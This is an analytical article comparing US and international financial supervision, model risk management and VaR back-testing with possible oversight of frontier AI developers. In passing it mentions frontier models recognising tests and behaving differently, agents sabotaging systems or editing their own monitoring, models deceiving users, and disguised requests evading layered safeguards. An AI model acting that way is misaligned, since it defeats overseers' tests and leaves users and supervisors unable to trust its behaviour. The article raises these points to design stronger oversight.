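# Does consumer finance supervision offer a working template for auditing frontier AI models?

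## How financial regulators supervise algorithms

In financial supervision, officials continually oversee banks, lenders, insurers and trading firms. They can demand non-public information and use their judgement to decide what a firm must change. They have dealt with algorithms for decades because financial firms adopted them early. Lenders use credit scores to decide whom to refuse, insurers set premiums with pricing models, trading firms run programs that send orders to an exchange without a person approving each one, and banks estimate their possible losses with statistical models. Officials usually supervise the firm that uses an algorithm rather than the algorithm itself, which they examine through the firm's records, its staff and the results for its customers.

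The practice drew attention outside finance in September 2026, when Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, cited bank supervisors as the precedent for placing outside evaluators inside AI companies. Whether the precedent holds depends a good deal on what supervisors do, and people often confuse supervision with rule-writing and auditing.

### Rules, supervision and audits

Regulators write rules publicly and in advance, and each rule applies to every firm of a given kind. For example, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, prohibit US lenders from discriminating against applicants on grounds such as race or sex. Supervision, by contrast, deals with one firm at a time. *Evolving Bank Supervision*, a 2024 speech by Michael Hsu, then acting head of the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), compares regulation to speed limits,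 which a driver can obey and still drive dangerously, and supervision to safe driving.

In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, a post for the research organisation GovAI, Peter Wills describes supervision as a combination of two powers. Supervisors can read internal documents, interview employees and sit in on meetings without opening a formal investigation. They can then choose a response, such as informal advice, a demand for changes, a delay to a product launch or an enforcement case. Wills wants governments to supervise AI developers this way, but he warns that officials may go easy on an industry that pays far better than government does, that they may act arbitrarily, and that the secrets they collect make them a target for hackers.

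An audit is narrower than supervision. The auditor compares a claim or practice with a standard and reports whether the two match. Some auditors work inside the firm, in a department separate from the one they check, and others work for an outside company that the firm hires. Either way, the auditor normally cannot order anyone to change anything. Supervisors also do plenty of auditing (Hsu mentions that some people see them as "quasi-auditors" who check whether a bank follows its own procedures), but they can ask about matters that no standard covers and press for an answer. An evaluator who has complete access to an AI developer but no power to require changes is performing an audit, no matter how long the evaluator stays on site.

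### Who oversees whom

The United States divides financial supervision among many agencies, according to a firm's charter, its size and what it sells. Three federal agencies supervise banks for safety: the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which also insures deposits. Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) in 2010 to oversee compliance with consumer law. According to the overview of its examination manual (CFPB, 2017), the bureau examines banks and credit unions with more than $10 billion in assets, along with mortgage, payday and private student lenders and the larger firms in some other markets. Smaller banks' usual regulators also oversee their compliance with consumer law.

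Each state regulates insurance through its own department. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) oversees brokers, investment advisers and exchanges. It also oversees the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that does much of the routine examining of brokers.

| Firms | United States | United Kingdom | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banks, for safety | OCC (national banks); Federal Reserve (holding companies and state-chartered member banks); FDIC (other state-chartered banks) | Prudential Regulation Authority, part of the Bank of England | European Central Bank for the largest euro-area banks; national authorities for most others |
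| Lenders, for treatment of customers | CFPB; the bank agencies for smaller banks; state authorities | Financial Conduct Authority | National authorities |
| Insurers | State insurance departments | Prudential Regulation Authority for solvency; Financial Conduct Authority for conduct | National authorities, with a European agency coordinating |
| Brokers and trading firms | SEC and FINRA | Mainly the Financial Conduct Authority | National authorities, with a European agency coordinating |

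None of these agencies specializes in algorithms. Both the OCC and the CFPB can examine a large national bank's scoring model, the OCC to check whether it predicts losses and the CFPB to check whether it discriminates.

### One examination from start to finish

The example here is a credit card lender that scores applicants with a machine-learning model. The CFPB's *Supervisory Highlights* (2025) covers real examinations of such lenders, without naming them. The examination steps come from *BCFP Supervision and Examination Process* (2017), a chapter of the CFPB's *Supervision Exam Manual*. According to the manual's index, the bureau last revised that chapter in 2019. The CFPB's (2026) outline for newly supervised firms follows much the same order.

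The examiner in charge starts with information the government already has, including consumer complaints, reports from earlier examinations, data from other agencies and press coverage. The examiner uses this to write a scope summary, which describes the apparent risks to customers and what the team will review. About 60 days before the team arrives, the examiner contacts the lender's management to discuss the information request, a list of documents and data tailored to that firm and to a fixed review period. For a lender with a scoring model, a sensible request would include the model's documentation and a file of applications with their scores and outcomes.

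Once on site, the team interviews staff, watches them work and does transaction testing, which means pulling individual records and checking how the firm treated those customers. In the card examinations, the teams looked at how lenders used scoring models to accept applicants and set their prices. According to a summary by the law firm Orrick (2025), examiners found disparities in outcomes for Black and Hispanic applicants compared with white applicants, and the bureau suggested that the way lenders had built or used their models may have contributed. Examiners can measure a disparity fairly directly from application files, but tracing it to a particular modelling choice is harder.

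At a closing meeting, the examiner in charge tells management the preliminary findings and a recommended rating, from 1 (best) to 5. Headquarters staff review both before they become final. The rating is a judgement about the lender's whole system for complying with the law, not an average of component scores. A lender that broke the law can still get a 2, or even a 1, if it caught the violation itself, fixed it promptly and did little harm. Examiners can also give a 3 to a lender with no violations if they expect its weak controls to lead to violations later.

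The final report lists required corrective actions, with a time frame for each. Examiners list the serious ones, and any repeat deficiencies, as "matters requiring attention" (MRAs) for the board of directors to address. They can also add recommendations, but the bureau doesn't require the lender to act on them.

The next examination team begins by reading the previous report and the record of how the lender responded. Most supervisory work never reaches the bureau's enforcement division, but the bureau can refer a problem there if it is bad enough. The division can seek refunds for customers, penalties and limits on the firm's activities.

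Banks generally get an on-site safety examination every 12 months, or every 18 if they are small and sound. The agencies made more banks eligible for the 18-month cycle in September 2026, according to the Federal Reserve's *Agencies reduce regulatory burden for community banks* (2026). The change covers nearly 200 banks, according to Law360's *Regulators Expand Examination Cycle For More Banks*. The CFPB chooses firms to examine based on risk and never examines some of them. It also runs horizontal reviews, in which examiners ask several firms the same question at once. Hsu writes that horizontal teams gained standing at the bank agencies after the 2008 financial crisis showed that a team assigned to a single giant bank could not see enough, even with resident examiners working there full-time.

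Nearly all of this supervision is confidential. The rationale is that bankers will speak candidly only if their words stay private. That may well be true, but it leaves outsiders with little evidence for judging the supervision. They now have even less, because the CFPB has quietly removed supervisory reports from its website, as *In ongoing records purge, CFPB deletes supervisory reports* (Berry, 2026) reported. Some of what is known about recent examinations comes from leaks. According to three people cited in *US consumer watchdog examiners adopt lighter touch amid pressure and threats* (Gillison, 2026), more than half of the CFPB examinations that resumed in spring 2026 went through "expedited review", which means examiners identified minor lapses at most. The same people said expedited review was historically rare.

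### Protecting customers and protecting the bank

Consumer protection examiners look for harm that a firm has done, or is likely to do, to its customers, usually in breach of a specific law. Much of their evidence is in files. For instance, the FDIC's consumer compliance examiners typically review a bank's activities over a discrete period, according to the agency's *Review and Analysis*. Safety supervisors, by contrast, try to prevent a bank from failing, which would cause losses for the deposit insurance fund and perhaps a panic at other banks.

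In *Is Bank Supervision Fit for Purpose?*, Daniel Tarullo, a Harvard law professor and former Federal Reserve governor, contrasts bank regulators with environmental regulators, who can measure what a plant puts into the air. Nobody can measure a bank's probability of failing, so regulators could not enforce a rule that capped it at, say, 1%. They rely instead on proxies they can observe, chiefly equity capital (the owners' money, which absorbs losses first) and liquidity (cash and assets the bank can quickly turn into cash). Supervisors are there to catch what these proxies miss.

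Bank supervisors do not reliably catch serious problems. Silicon Valley Bank, Signature Bank and First Republic Bank failed in spring 2023, though they had apparently complied with nearly all applicable rules for most of the period investigators reviewed. Tarullo thinks such failures will recur even under agency heads who believe in strong supervision, because senior officials cannot easily tell whether an examiner's judgement was good. They therefore impose procedures, which discourage examiners from using judgement. Tarullo grants that three case studies are not enough to condemn supervision as a whole.

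In August 2026 the OCC and FDIC focused safety supervision more on financial harm. Their joint rule, *Unsafe or Unsound Practices and Matters Requiring Attention* (OCC, 2026), lets examiners issue an MRA only for an actual violation of banking-related law or for an imprudent practice tied to material financial harm to the bank or the deposit insurance fund. For lesser weaknesses, examiners can offer a "supervisory observation", and the bank decides how to respond. The Federal Reserve did not join the rule but adopted comparable standards through guidance, according to Crowell & Moring's *OCC and FDIC Redefine “Unsafe or Unsound Practices”* (2026).

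Opponents objected that weak policies and procedures give early warning of financial trouble, and that the agencies were neglecting risks to consumers. The agencies replied in the Federal Register (2026) that their experience did not support the early-warning claim. Whoever is right about banks, the objection is stronger for AI. Banks report their finances every quarter, but an AI developer's financial statements don't show its chance of causing a disaster, and policies, controls and test records are much of what an outsider could inspect.

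### A credit score and a frontier model

A credit score is a single number with one purpose, which is to rank borrowers by how likely they are to fall seriously behind on their payments, usually within a year or two. Anyone with the repayment records can check it. Suppose a lender's model puts 1,000 borrowers in a band with a predicted default rate of 3%. About 30 should default, and if they default independently of one another, the count will rarely be more than 11 above or below that. If 80 default, either the model is wrong or something like a recession hit many of them together, which examiners can also investigate. The check doesn't cover people the lender refused, because the lender never learns whether they would have repaid.

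A frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, has no such column of results. People use the same model to write software, draft contracts and ask about their health. As an agent, it also takes actions, such as running code or sending messages, over many steps and with little human attention. Its developer cannot list the uses in advance, let alone the correct output for each. Some harms, such as wrong answers, are common enough to count. Others are rare and severe, such as help with building a biological weapon, or an agent that sabotages the systems it works on.

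If testers run *n* independent trials of a model and see no failures, they can say with 95% confidence only that its failure rate is below about 3/*n*. To show that it fails less than once in a million tasks, they need about three million trials without a failure, drawn from the same mix of tasks that users will bring. Even such rare failures matter, because a widely used model completes a million tasks very quickly. Frontier models can also sometimes recognise a test and behave differently in it, which no credit-scoring formula does.

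The worst risks of a frontier model therefore resemble a bank's risk of failure more than they resemble a discriminatory loan. Bank supervisors can use capital as a proxy for the risk of failure, and regulators can draw on a long record of bank losses when they set capital requirements. Nobody has an equivalent number for the harm a model might do. Wills treats this uncertainty as a reason to prefer supervision to fixed rules, because officials can learn before they commit themselves. That is a fair argument for giving officials access, but a weaker one for trusting their discretion, because their judgment is limited by what they can check.

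### What counts as working

A supervisory practice worked if it found or prevented harm that the firm had missed or hidden, and the firm changed. A practice that produced paperwork without these results was hollow. Hsu concedes that supervisors themselves drift towards hollow work, ticking boxes and treating each as equally important, especially after public criticism has made them afraid of mistakes.

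Showing that supervision worked requires evidence that it contributed to a good outcome. Hsu gives OCC examiners part of the credit for how banks fared in July 2024, when a faulty software update from the security company CrowdStrike disrupted airlines but left bank operations largely unaffected. He may be right, since his examiners had pushed banks on technology risk for years. But banks had their own reasons to invest in resilience, and he names no defect that an examiner found and a bank then fixed.

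A supervisory practice transfers to frontier models if the conditions it relies on exist there: a defined use, observable outcomes, a test the firm cannot shape, and authority to act on the result. Credit scoring nearly meets all four. Lenders use the score to make loans, defaults show up within a year or two, examiners choose which files to review, and a statute authorizes the remedy.

Supervision depends on regulators using their legal authority as well as having it. The CFPB kept its examination powers through 2025 and 2026 but used them less, to reduce the burden on firms and, in its view, to respect the limits of its statute. The GAO's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau*, a December 2026 review by the audit office of Congress, reports that the bureau closed 83% of its ongoing examinations and dropped 57% of its enforcement cases. It also reports that the bureau has opened one new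 case under its new priorities, compared with 8 to 56 a year historically, and lost almost 40% of its staff between January 2025 and July 2026.

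## Listing models, ranking their risk and validating them

Banks test their own models, and examiners check how well the banks did so. Bankers call their side of this work model risk management. Examiners rarely test the models themselves because a large bank can have hundreds, and no examination team has time to rebuild them all.

According to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin to national banks, the OCC and the Federal Reserve issued joint guidance on managing model risk in April 2011, and the FDIC adopted it in 2017. The guidance is usually known by its Federal Reserve number, SR 11-7. On 17 April 2026 the three agencies replaced it with a shorter document, SR 26-2. The steps are mostly the same, but banks are now under much less pressure to follow them.

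### The steps, from inventory to monitoring

A bank first has to decide what counts as a model. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which contains the text of SR 26-2, defines a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn input data into quantitative estimates. A credit score fits this definition, but a spreadsheet that adds up branch expenses doesn't. Neither does a program that rejects every applicant under 18, because it follows a fixed rule with no theory behind it.

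The bank then lists its models, including those still under development, in an inventory. Under SR 11-7, a full entry gave the model's purpose, any restrictions on its use, its inputs, the people responsible for it, and the dates of past and planned validation. Under SR 26-2, the bank decides what to include, as long as the inventory has enough information for someone to understand the risk of each model and of all the models together. The combined risk matters because models can share inputs. If one forecast of house prices feeds both a bank's mortgage-loss model and its capital plan, a bad forecast makes both unreliable, and a review of either model alone would not reveal that shared risk.

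Next, the bank ranks the models so that it can focus on those whose errors would do the most harm. A model's "materiality" combines its exposure and its purpose. Exposure is how much of the bank's business depends on the model's output, which the bank can often measure in dollars. Purpose is what the bank uses the output for, and models that the bank needs to meet regulatory requirements or manage financial risk generally rank higher. The bank also considers what the agencies call inherent risk, which depends on how complex the model is, how many assumptions it needs and how good its data are.

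Suppose a bank uses a simple formula to score applicants for a $20 billion credit card business, and a complex neural network to decide which customers receive a marketing email. The network is harder to understand, but the bank loses little if it is wrong. The bank can deem the network immaterial, keep it on its list of models and monitor whether its use grows, while the credit card formula goes through full validation.

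Validation generally comes before a bank first uses a model. A bank that needs the model urgently can start earlier, but good practice is then to tell users about the gaps and limit how they use it. Reviewers first check conceptual soundness, meaning whether the design makes sense for the job. They look at the developers' data, assumptions, method and tests. For the card score, they might notice that all the training data came from years of low unemployment. Such a score could rank borrowers correctly and still badly underestimate losses in a recession. Where a model has little theory to examine, as with much machine learning, reviewers can compare it with other models or use techniques that estimate how much each input contributed to the result.

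Reviewers also do outcomes analysis, which compares the model's outputs with what happened. Developers can do some of this before launch by testing the model on data they held back, or by fitting it to older records and testing it on newer ones. The rest requires results from after launch. The bank sets thresholds for acceptable error and adjusts, recalibrates or rebuilds a model that repeatedly exceeds them.

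Monitoring continues after approval because a model can get worse as customers, markets and products change, even if nobody has changed the model. A bank might also use a model for a job it wasn't built for, such as applying a score developed on homeowners to set credit limits for students. The agencies warn that even a sound, accurate model can be high-risk if people misuse it.

All of these checks depend on "effective challenge", meaning criticism from people who have the expertise to find a flaw, enough independence to be objective, and the standing to get the model changed. If a junior analyst finds an error in a trading desk's model but the head of trading can ignore the analyst, the bank doesn't have effective challenge, even if the analyst has the expertise and independence. A bank's internal auditors generally check whether the people responsible for validation did it rigorously and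 followed the bank's policies, rather than repeating the validation themselves.

Banks also buy models from vendors, who may refuse to share their code, training data or methods, but the banks must still validate these models. This is manageable for a purchased credit score, because a bank can learn roughly how the score works and compare it with its own customers' repayment records. The vendor's secrecy is most of a problem when the bank has no such records.

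### What the agencies loosened in 2026

| | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Main audience | Banks of all sizes under the OCC and Federal Reserve, in proportion to their use of models; the FDIC generally exempted banks below $1 billion in assets | Banks with more than $30 billion in assets |
| What counts as a model | Quantitative methods that use theory to produce estimates | Only "complex" ones |
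| Harm in view | Financial loss, bad decisions and damage to reputation | "Adverse financial consequences" |
| Regular review | At least once a year for each model | Depends on the model |
| Failure to follow the guidance | Examiners often wrote findings about it | No supervisory criticism for that alone |
| Generative and agentic AI | No mention | Out of scope |

The guidance may still be relevant to a bank below the $30 billion threshold if it relies heavily on complicated models or has branched out from traditional community banking. The agencies had already been easing expectations for smaller banks. In 2025 the OCC told community banks that the old guidance didn't require them to validate models every year. In April 2026 the OCC also withdrew its handbook on model risk and a 1997 bulletin on how to examine credit scoring models. SR 26-2 has nothing specific on credit scoring to replace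 that bulletin.

The agencies attribute the changes to experience, feedback from industry and advances in modelling. They give no figures for what the old guidance cost banks or for the losses it prevented, so it's hard to judge whether the new guidance balances the two better.

The sentence on supervisory criticism in SR 26-2 probably matters most. According to the Federal Reserve, the guidance contains no enforceable standards, and a bank won't face criticism for not complying with it. A footnote preserves the agencies' power to act when poor management of model risk leads to a violation of law or an unsafe practice. An examiner therefore can't criticize a bank merely for having no model inventory. An MRA would also be hard to justify under the OCC and FDIC's August 2026 rule, since a missing inventory doesn't by itself amount to material financial harm. Whatever legal force guidance should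 have, examiners can now do less about a bank that neglects this work.

Another footnote excludes generative AI, which produces text, images or code, and agentic AI, which takes actions, because the agencies consider both "novel and rapidly evolving". Novelty reasonably explains the lack of detailed standards, but it is a strange reason to leave out the systems that banks understand least. The guidance still covers other machine learning, and the footnote leaves banks to work out suitable controls for the excluded tools under their ordinary risk management. *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, an opinion article (Stanley, 2026), argues that banks still have to face the risks. Critics in American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* complain that bankers have to sort out the concerns about agentic AI themselves.

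In April the regulators promised to request public comment on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic systems. According to Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026), Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, has called for a review of whether existing guidance on AI is "fit for the future".

### What examiners ask about generative AI anyway

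Examiners didn't wait for the review and were already asking about AI in routine bank examinations by June 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026), which cited Reuters. *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) cited six people familiar with the matter who said in October that regulators were stepping up efforts to contain AI risks. *US bank regulator issues first-ever AI guidance for examiners* (Schroeder, 2026) reported that US regulators have been asking banks how they use advanced AI models, what limits they put on them and how they monitor them. These questions cover inventory, permitted use and monitoring, so examiners have in effect applied the old steps to systems that the guidance excludes.

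On 16 September the Conference of State Bank Supervisors, the association of state banking regulators, released an "AI Supervisory Framework" for examiners of state-chartered banks and state-licensed nonbank financial firms, according to the announcement carried by Targeted News Service. The framework contains questions examiners may ask, documents they may request and tiers for ranking risk, according to Pape (2026), in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*. PYMNTS's *State Regulators Give Banks an AI Exam Playbook as Federal Gap Persists* (2026) notes that it also covers generative AI. State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, most of them with assets far below $30 billion, so the states are filling gaps in SR 26-2's coverage of both smaller banks and generative AI.

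According to PYMNTS's *Exam Prep* (2026), the first question a bank should expect is where it uses AI. This can be hard to answer. A bank knows about the credit model it spent a year building, but it may not know that a supplier added a text generator to the bank's customer-service software last month, or that its analysts paste spreadsheets into a chatbot.

Banks can also use a framework that an industry and government group produced in February. According to the ABA Banking Journal (2026), it is a financial-industry version of the AI risk framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal standards body. It includes a questionnaire on how far a firm has adopted AI and a table that matches risks with controls.

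On 4 November, the OCC gave national bank examiners their own framework, *Super Intelligence* (2026). Following an executive order from that autumn, the agency uses "super intelligence" for what US law had called artificial intelligence. The OCC (2026) says the framework applies mainly to generative and agentic systems, since SR 26-2 already covers the rest. Under the framework, examiners should consider how AI changes the risks a bank already has, such as bad loans or failed operations, rather than treat it as a separate category of risk.

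The framework ranks systems differently from SR 26-2. The OCC suggests ranking them by the consequences of a failure, how much authority the bank has given them and how closely people monitor them, rather than by technical sophistication. A simple rules-based agent that can initiate payments could rank above an advanced model that only helps staff with internal drafts, though the agent might not count as a model under SR 26-2.

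*OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, gives the details. Before it deploys a system, a bank may write down what the system is and isn't for, who can start it, which data and other systems it can reach, what actions it can take, and when a person must review or suspend it. The bank can then link this record to its inventory. Depending on the use, a person either approves each action beforehand or watches and can step in. Watching only helps if the person has a practical way to step in in time. Validation may also have to change, because a generative model can give different answers to the same question and a vendor can update it at any time. The bank may need to monitor for rare failures that could do serious harm, as well as tracking average performance.

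The framework places no requirements on banks, and nearly every item in it is qualified with "may" or "could". Schroeder notes that banks usually follow such guidance closely anyway. It is less certain that they will do so after being told in April that they can disregard SR 26-2 without criticism.

Six weeks before the OCC's framework came out, Harker (2026) argued in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* that examiners had tools to oversee banks' use of AI, even though federal guidance had stopped short of setting rules for it. Patrick Harker was president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia from 2015 to 2025, while SR 11-7 was in force, and now teaches at the Wharton School. For banks, the OCC's framework largely supports his case, since it adapts familiar steps and adds few new ones. For example, a bank that uses a language model to summarise complaints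 can restrict it to that task and carry out ordinary outcomes analysis by having staff grade a sample of 500 summaries.

But a bank can do this because it chose the task, whereas the company that trained the model has to consider the tasks chosen by all its users. Harker's template is for bank examiners, and extending it to developers takes more work.

### A back-test with a clear answer

Model validation works best when predictions are frequent, outcomes arrive quickly and nobody disputes what happened. Trading risk comes close to meeting these conditions. Each day, a bank with a trading business estimates its value-at-risk (VaR). If its one-day 99% VaR is $10 million, its model puts the chance of losing more than $10 million on the next trading day at 1%. By the evening of that day, the bank knows whether its loss exceeded the estimate, which is called an "exception".

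A correct model should average about 2.5 exceptions in 250 trading days, or roughly a year. Supervisors need to know how much that number can vary by chance. If exceptions are independent, the probability of exactly *k* of them is the number of ways to choose *k* days out of 250, multiplied by 0.01^*k* × 0.99^(250−*k*). Adding up these probabilities gives a correct model about an 11% chance of five or more exceptions and about a 1 in 4,000 chance of ten or more.

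The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international bank standards, based a traffic-light system on this arithmetic. The table shows how often a correct model and two bad ones would land in each zone. Losses exceed the VaR estimate twice as often as they should with one bad model, and three times as often with the other.

| Exceptions in 250 days | Zone | Correct model (1% of days) | Bad model (2% of days) | Worse model (3% of days) |
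|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | Green | 89.2% | 43.9% | 12.8% |
| 5 to 9 | Yellow | 10.8% | 53.1% | 65.1% |
| 10 or more | Red | 0.03% | 3.0% | 22.1% |

In the red zone, supervisors can presume that the model is wrong. In the yellow zone they ask for an explanation, because a decent model can produce that many exceptions by chance. The zones also affect how much capital a bank needs. Under the original 1996 rules, a bank multiplied its VaR by at least 3 to calculate its capital requirement for trading, and the multiplier rose to 3.4 with five exceptions and to 4 with ten. A bank with a poor model therefore had to hold more capital, without an examiner having to prove that the model's design was flawed.

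The test has several weaknesses. A model that underestimates risk badly enough to double the expected number of exceptions still gets a green light 44% of the time. The test ignores the size of exceptions, so a loss of $11 million and a loss of $1 billion each count once. It also assumes that exceptions are independent, but they tend to cluster during a crisis. Banks have a reason to report low risk figures, and there is evidence that some banks' models understate risk. Still, the test has a fixed prediction, a result the bank can't easily dispute and a penalty agreed beforehand, and no test of a frontier model has all three.

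### Why the same method fails for rare harms

VaR back-tests work because the Basel Committee picked an event that should happen two or three times a year. The worst failures of a frontier model are hopefully much rarer, so testers may not see one at all.

A clean test still puts the 3/*n* bound on the failure rate. If a model fails at rate *p*, the chance of no failures in *n* independent trials is (1−*p*)^*n*. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives a value very close to 3/*n* for large *n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

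After 3,000 trials without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.1%. That rate would be tolerable for some products, but over 10 million uses it would mean 10,000 failures. A single failure in *n* trials raises the upper bound on the rate from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*.

Attackers look for the inputs that testers missed, which makes test results less reassuring. Strictly speaking, the results also apply only to the version tested. If the developer retrains the model or changes its safeguards, someone has to argue that they still apply.

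Banks have the same problem with rare losses. The Basel formula for capital against bad loans aims to cover losses in all but one year in a thousand, and nobody has a thousand years of comparable loan data. Regulators fill the gap with theory and judgement, but they can base these on records of smaller losses, which AI developers lack.

Testers can do better than random trials by searching for failures. Finding one proves that it can happen, which is often enough reason to fix it, but doesn't show how frequently it will happen in use. If testers find none, that may only be because they weren't skilled enough at searching.

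Another approach is to stack safeguards and test each one separately. If a model complies with 1% of dangerous requests, a filter misses 1% of dangerous answers, and the two fail independently, one dangerous request in 10,000 gets through. But an attacker who disguises a request well enough to get it past the model may also get it past the filter, and the true figure could then be close to 1%. Bank validators call this aggregate risk, and it is one of the better reasons to keep an inventory that shows which models and safeguards share a weakness.

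### Ranking a model with no fixed purpose

A model's materiality depends on its purpose and exposure, but a frontier model has no fixed purpose for its developer to rank, and its exposure depends on how customers use it. A developer could reasonably give every frontier model the top rank, but the ranking would then no longer help it decide what to examine first.

One response is to regulate the company rather than the model. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue for this in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. They propose that a law should cover a developer because of a feature of the company, such as its annual spending on AI research, rather than a feature of its models or a list of their uses. Their illustrative threshold is $1 billion a year.

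Much of their case depends on problems with the alternatives. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Around the same time, OpenAI released o1, which gained much of its ability from extra computation while answering, and a much smaller version, o1-mini. The smaller model beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding, yet it would almost certainly have fallen below the threshold. Training computation is also hard to measure, partly because it is unclear whether to count failed training runs or the computation used to generate training data.

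A law could refer to dangerous abilities directly, but developers would then have a reason not to look for them. Ball and Ramakrishnan consider this particularly perverse because the public depends on developers for much of what it knows about these risks.

Regulating uses has its own problems. Ball and Ramakrishnan cite HB 1709, a 2025 Texas bill that would have required impact assessments for AI that affects important decisions about consumers. The bill was so broad that an employer might have needed an assessment to post a job advertisement on social media, because an algorithm decides who sees it. It would also have put the duty on the wrong people for some of the worst risks. Users, for example, are poorly placed to find out whether a model learned during training to deceive them.

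Some risks don't come from any single model. A spy could steal a developer's training methods, or an insider could sabotage its safety systems. Ball and Ramakrishnan also imagine a capable agent with no dangerous knowledge of biology and a weaker model that has it. Each might pass its own review even though the two are dangerous together. This is why they compare developers to banks rather than drug companies. What a manufacturer does after a drug ships doesn't normally make that drug more dangerous, but a failure in a bank's processes can make a safe product risky overnight.

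SR 26-2 shows why the comparison with banks is a good one. Its $30 billion threshold is applied to the company and determines which banks the guidance mainly concerns. Each bank then ranks its own models. The guidance can also apply to smaller banks with unusually risky models, and a spending threshold for AI developers would need a similar exception. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that automated research could make computing thresholds obsolete by reducing the computation needed for a powerful model. But that would also make powerful models cheaper, so a company could reach the frontier for less than $1 billion. They respond that lawmakers can change the amount and that companies change more slowly than models do. This is probably true for now, since they count only five to ten US firms at the frontier.

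An entity threshold determines whom to supervise but not what the supervisor should examine first. The OCC's method may help set that order because it ranks a system by what it is allowed to do. A developer can't list everything people will do with its model, but it controls many of the permissions. It knows which internal agents can change training code, which products can run commands on a customer's computer and which versions have weaker safeguards. An internal agent that can edit the monitoring system should probably rank above a public chatbot without tools, even if both use the same model. The ranking would cover deployments rather than models, and the developer would have to revise it whenever it granted a new permission.

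### Inventories, change logs and internal audit

Record-keeping is the easiest part for AI developers to adopt because it doesn't require anyone to predict what a model will do. A developer can list its models and their variants, the safeguards attached to each, the staff responsible, and where each model runs, including inside the company. Internal use belongs on the list because an agent can do damage there before the public sees the model.

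A change log would record every significant change to a model, its instructions, its tools or its safeguards, with the date, the reason and the person who approved it. Supervisors could use the log to check whether the version that testers evaluated is the one the developer released. Banks could use it to learn when a vendor has updated a model, so that they can revalidate it.

Effective challenge is harder to copy. Large developers have people with the expertise to criticise a model, but their independence is more doubtful when their pay depends on the company's success. The Federal Reserve specifically mentions conflicts of interest between the people who build models and those who validate them. The most important test is whether reviewers have enough standing to change decisions. An examiner could check the records for cases where a reviewer's objection delayed a release, cut a permission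 or got a safeguard rebuilt. If a developer can't produce one example from several years of releases, its reviewers are very likely ineffective.

In *Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function* (2023), AI governance researcher Jonas Schuett proposes that developers use internal auditors to look for weaknesses in their risk management. The auditors would be independent of senior management and report to the board, which might otherwise hear about risks only from the executives who want to launch the product. Employees could also bring concerns to the auditors. Schuett acknowledges that internal audit slows a company down, that senior managers can capture it and that its value depends on auditors being able to recognise bad practices. Capture seems the most serious problem, because the company still employs the auditors. Outside supervisors could reduce it by reading the audit reports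 and speaking to the auditors without management present.

A newer proposal, an audit of comprehension, would check whether an AI developer has adopted a training method that none of its employees can explain. SR 26-2 barely touches this problem. Validators normally assume that somebody at the bank understands how a model works, because somebody there or at a vendor designed it. But AI developers are trying to automate much of their own research, and their staff may end up adopting a training method that an AI system devised.

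The auditor could sample the AI-produced changes that the company had adopted and ask the employee responsible for each to explain, without help from an AI system, why it works, what it assumes and what evidence would show that it had failed. The auditor could then plant an error in a similar piece of work and see whether the reviewers catch it. The planted error is the better measure, since people can learn to explain fluently something they don't understand. A high failure rate would show the board that its reviewers were approving work they couldn't evaluate. The company could then treat the work as a bank treats a model that it has to use before validation is complete, with narrower permissions and closer monitoring until someone can explain it. Neither exercise would prove that the research is safe, and a correct result can be hard for anyone to explain.

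## Checking whether a firm's own risk measurements can be trusted

Banks mostly validate their own models. This works less well when a bank gains from a particular result, as it does when its models help set how much capital it must hold. Banks regard capital as expensive, so a low risk estimate saves them money whether or not it is accurate. Regulators have let large banks use their own models this way since the late 1990s, first for trading risk and then for loans, which is long enough for researchers to study the results.

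### Loans that defaulted more often than predicted

The Basel II accord of 2004 gave banks two ways to calculate the capital they must hold against loans. Under the traditional approach, regulators assign a fixed weight to each type of loan. Under the model-based approach, the bank estimates each borrower's probability of default, and a formula turns that estimate into a capital requirement.

For a $100 million corporate loan with a 1% probability of default, the formula first calculates the default rate on such loans in the worst year in a thousand, about 14%. It subtracts the 1% that the bank should expect anyway, assumes that the bank loses 45% of the money when a borrower defaults, and adds an amount for the length of the loan. If the loan runs for two and a half years, the bank needs about $7.4 million of capital. If the bank reports a probability of 0.5% instead, it needs about $5.6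 million, a quarter less.

An error of that size is hard to catch. Among 1,000 such loans, a supervisor would expect five defaults a year at the reported rate and ten at the true one. But even if defaults were independent, an honest bank with a real default rate of 0.5% would see ten or more in about 3% of years. In practice defaults are correlated, so this would happen more often.

German banks began moving to the model-based approach in 2007, one portfolio at a time, so a single bank could hold some loans whose capital requirements depended on its own risk estimates and others whose requirements did not. Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2015), in a draft of *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, used this staggered rollout and individual loan records to compare the two groups. The banks' estimates were 0.5 to 1 percentage points below actual default rates. Loans made under the model-based approach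 defaulted more often and lost more money, yet carried significantly lower capital requirements.

The financial crisis does not seem to explain the banks' low risk estimates, although it began just as the new rules took effect and would have made anyone's forecasts look optimistic. *Risk weights, lending, and financial stability*, a related paper on German lending, found no such error in the estimates for loans still under the traditional approach. The banks' interest rates are even harder to reconcile with an innocent mistake. They charged more for the loans they made under the model-based approach, which suggests that they knew about risk that their regulatory estimates left out.

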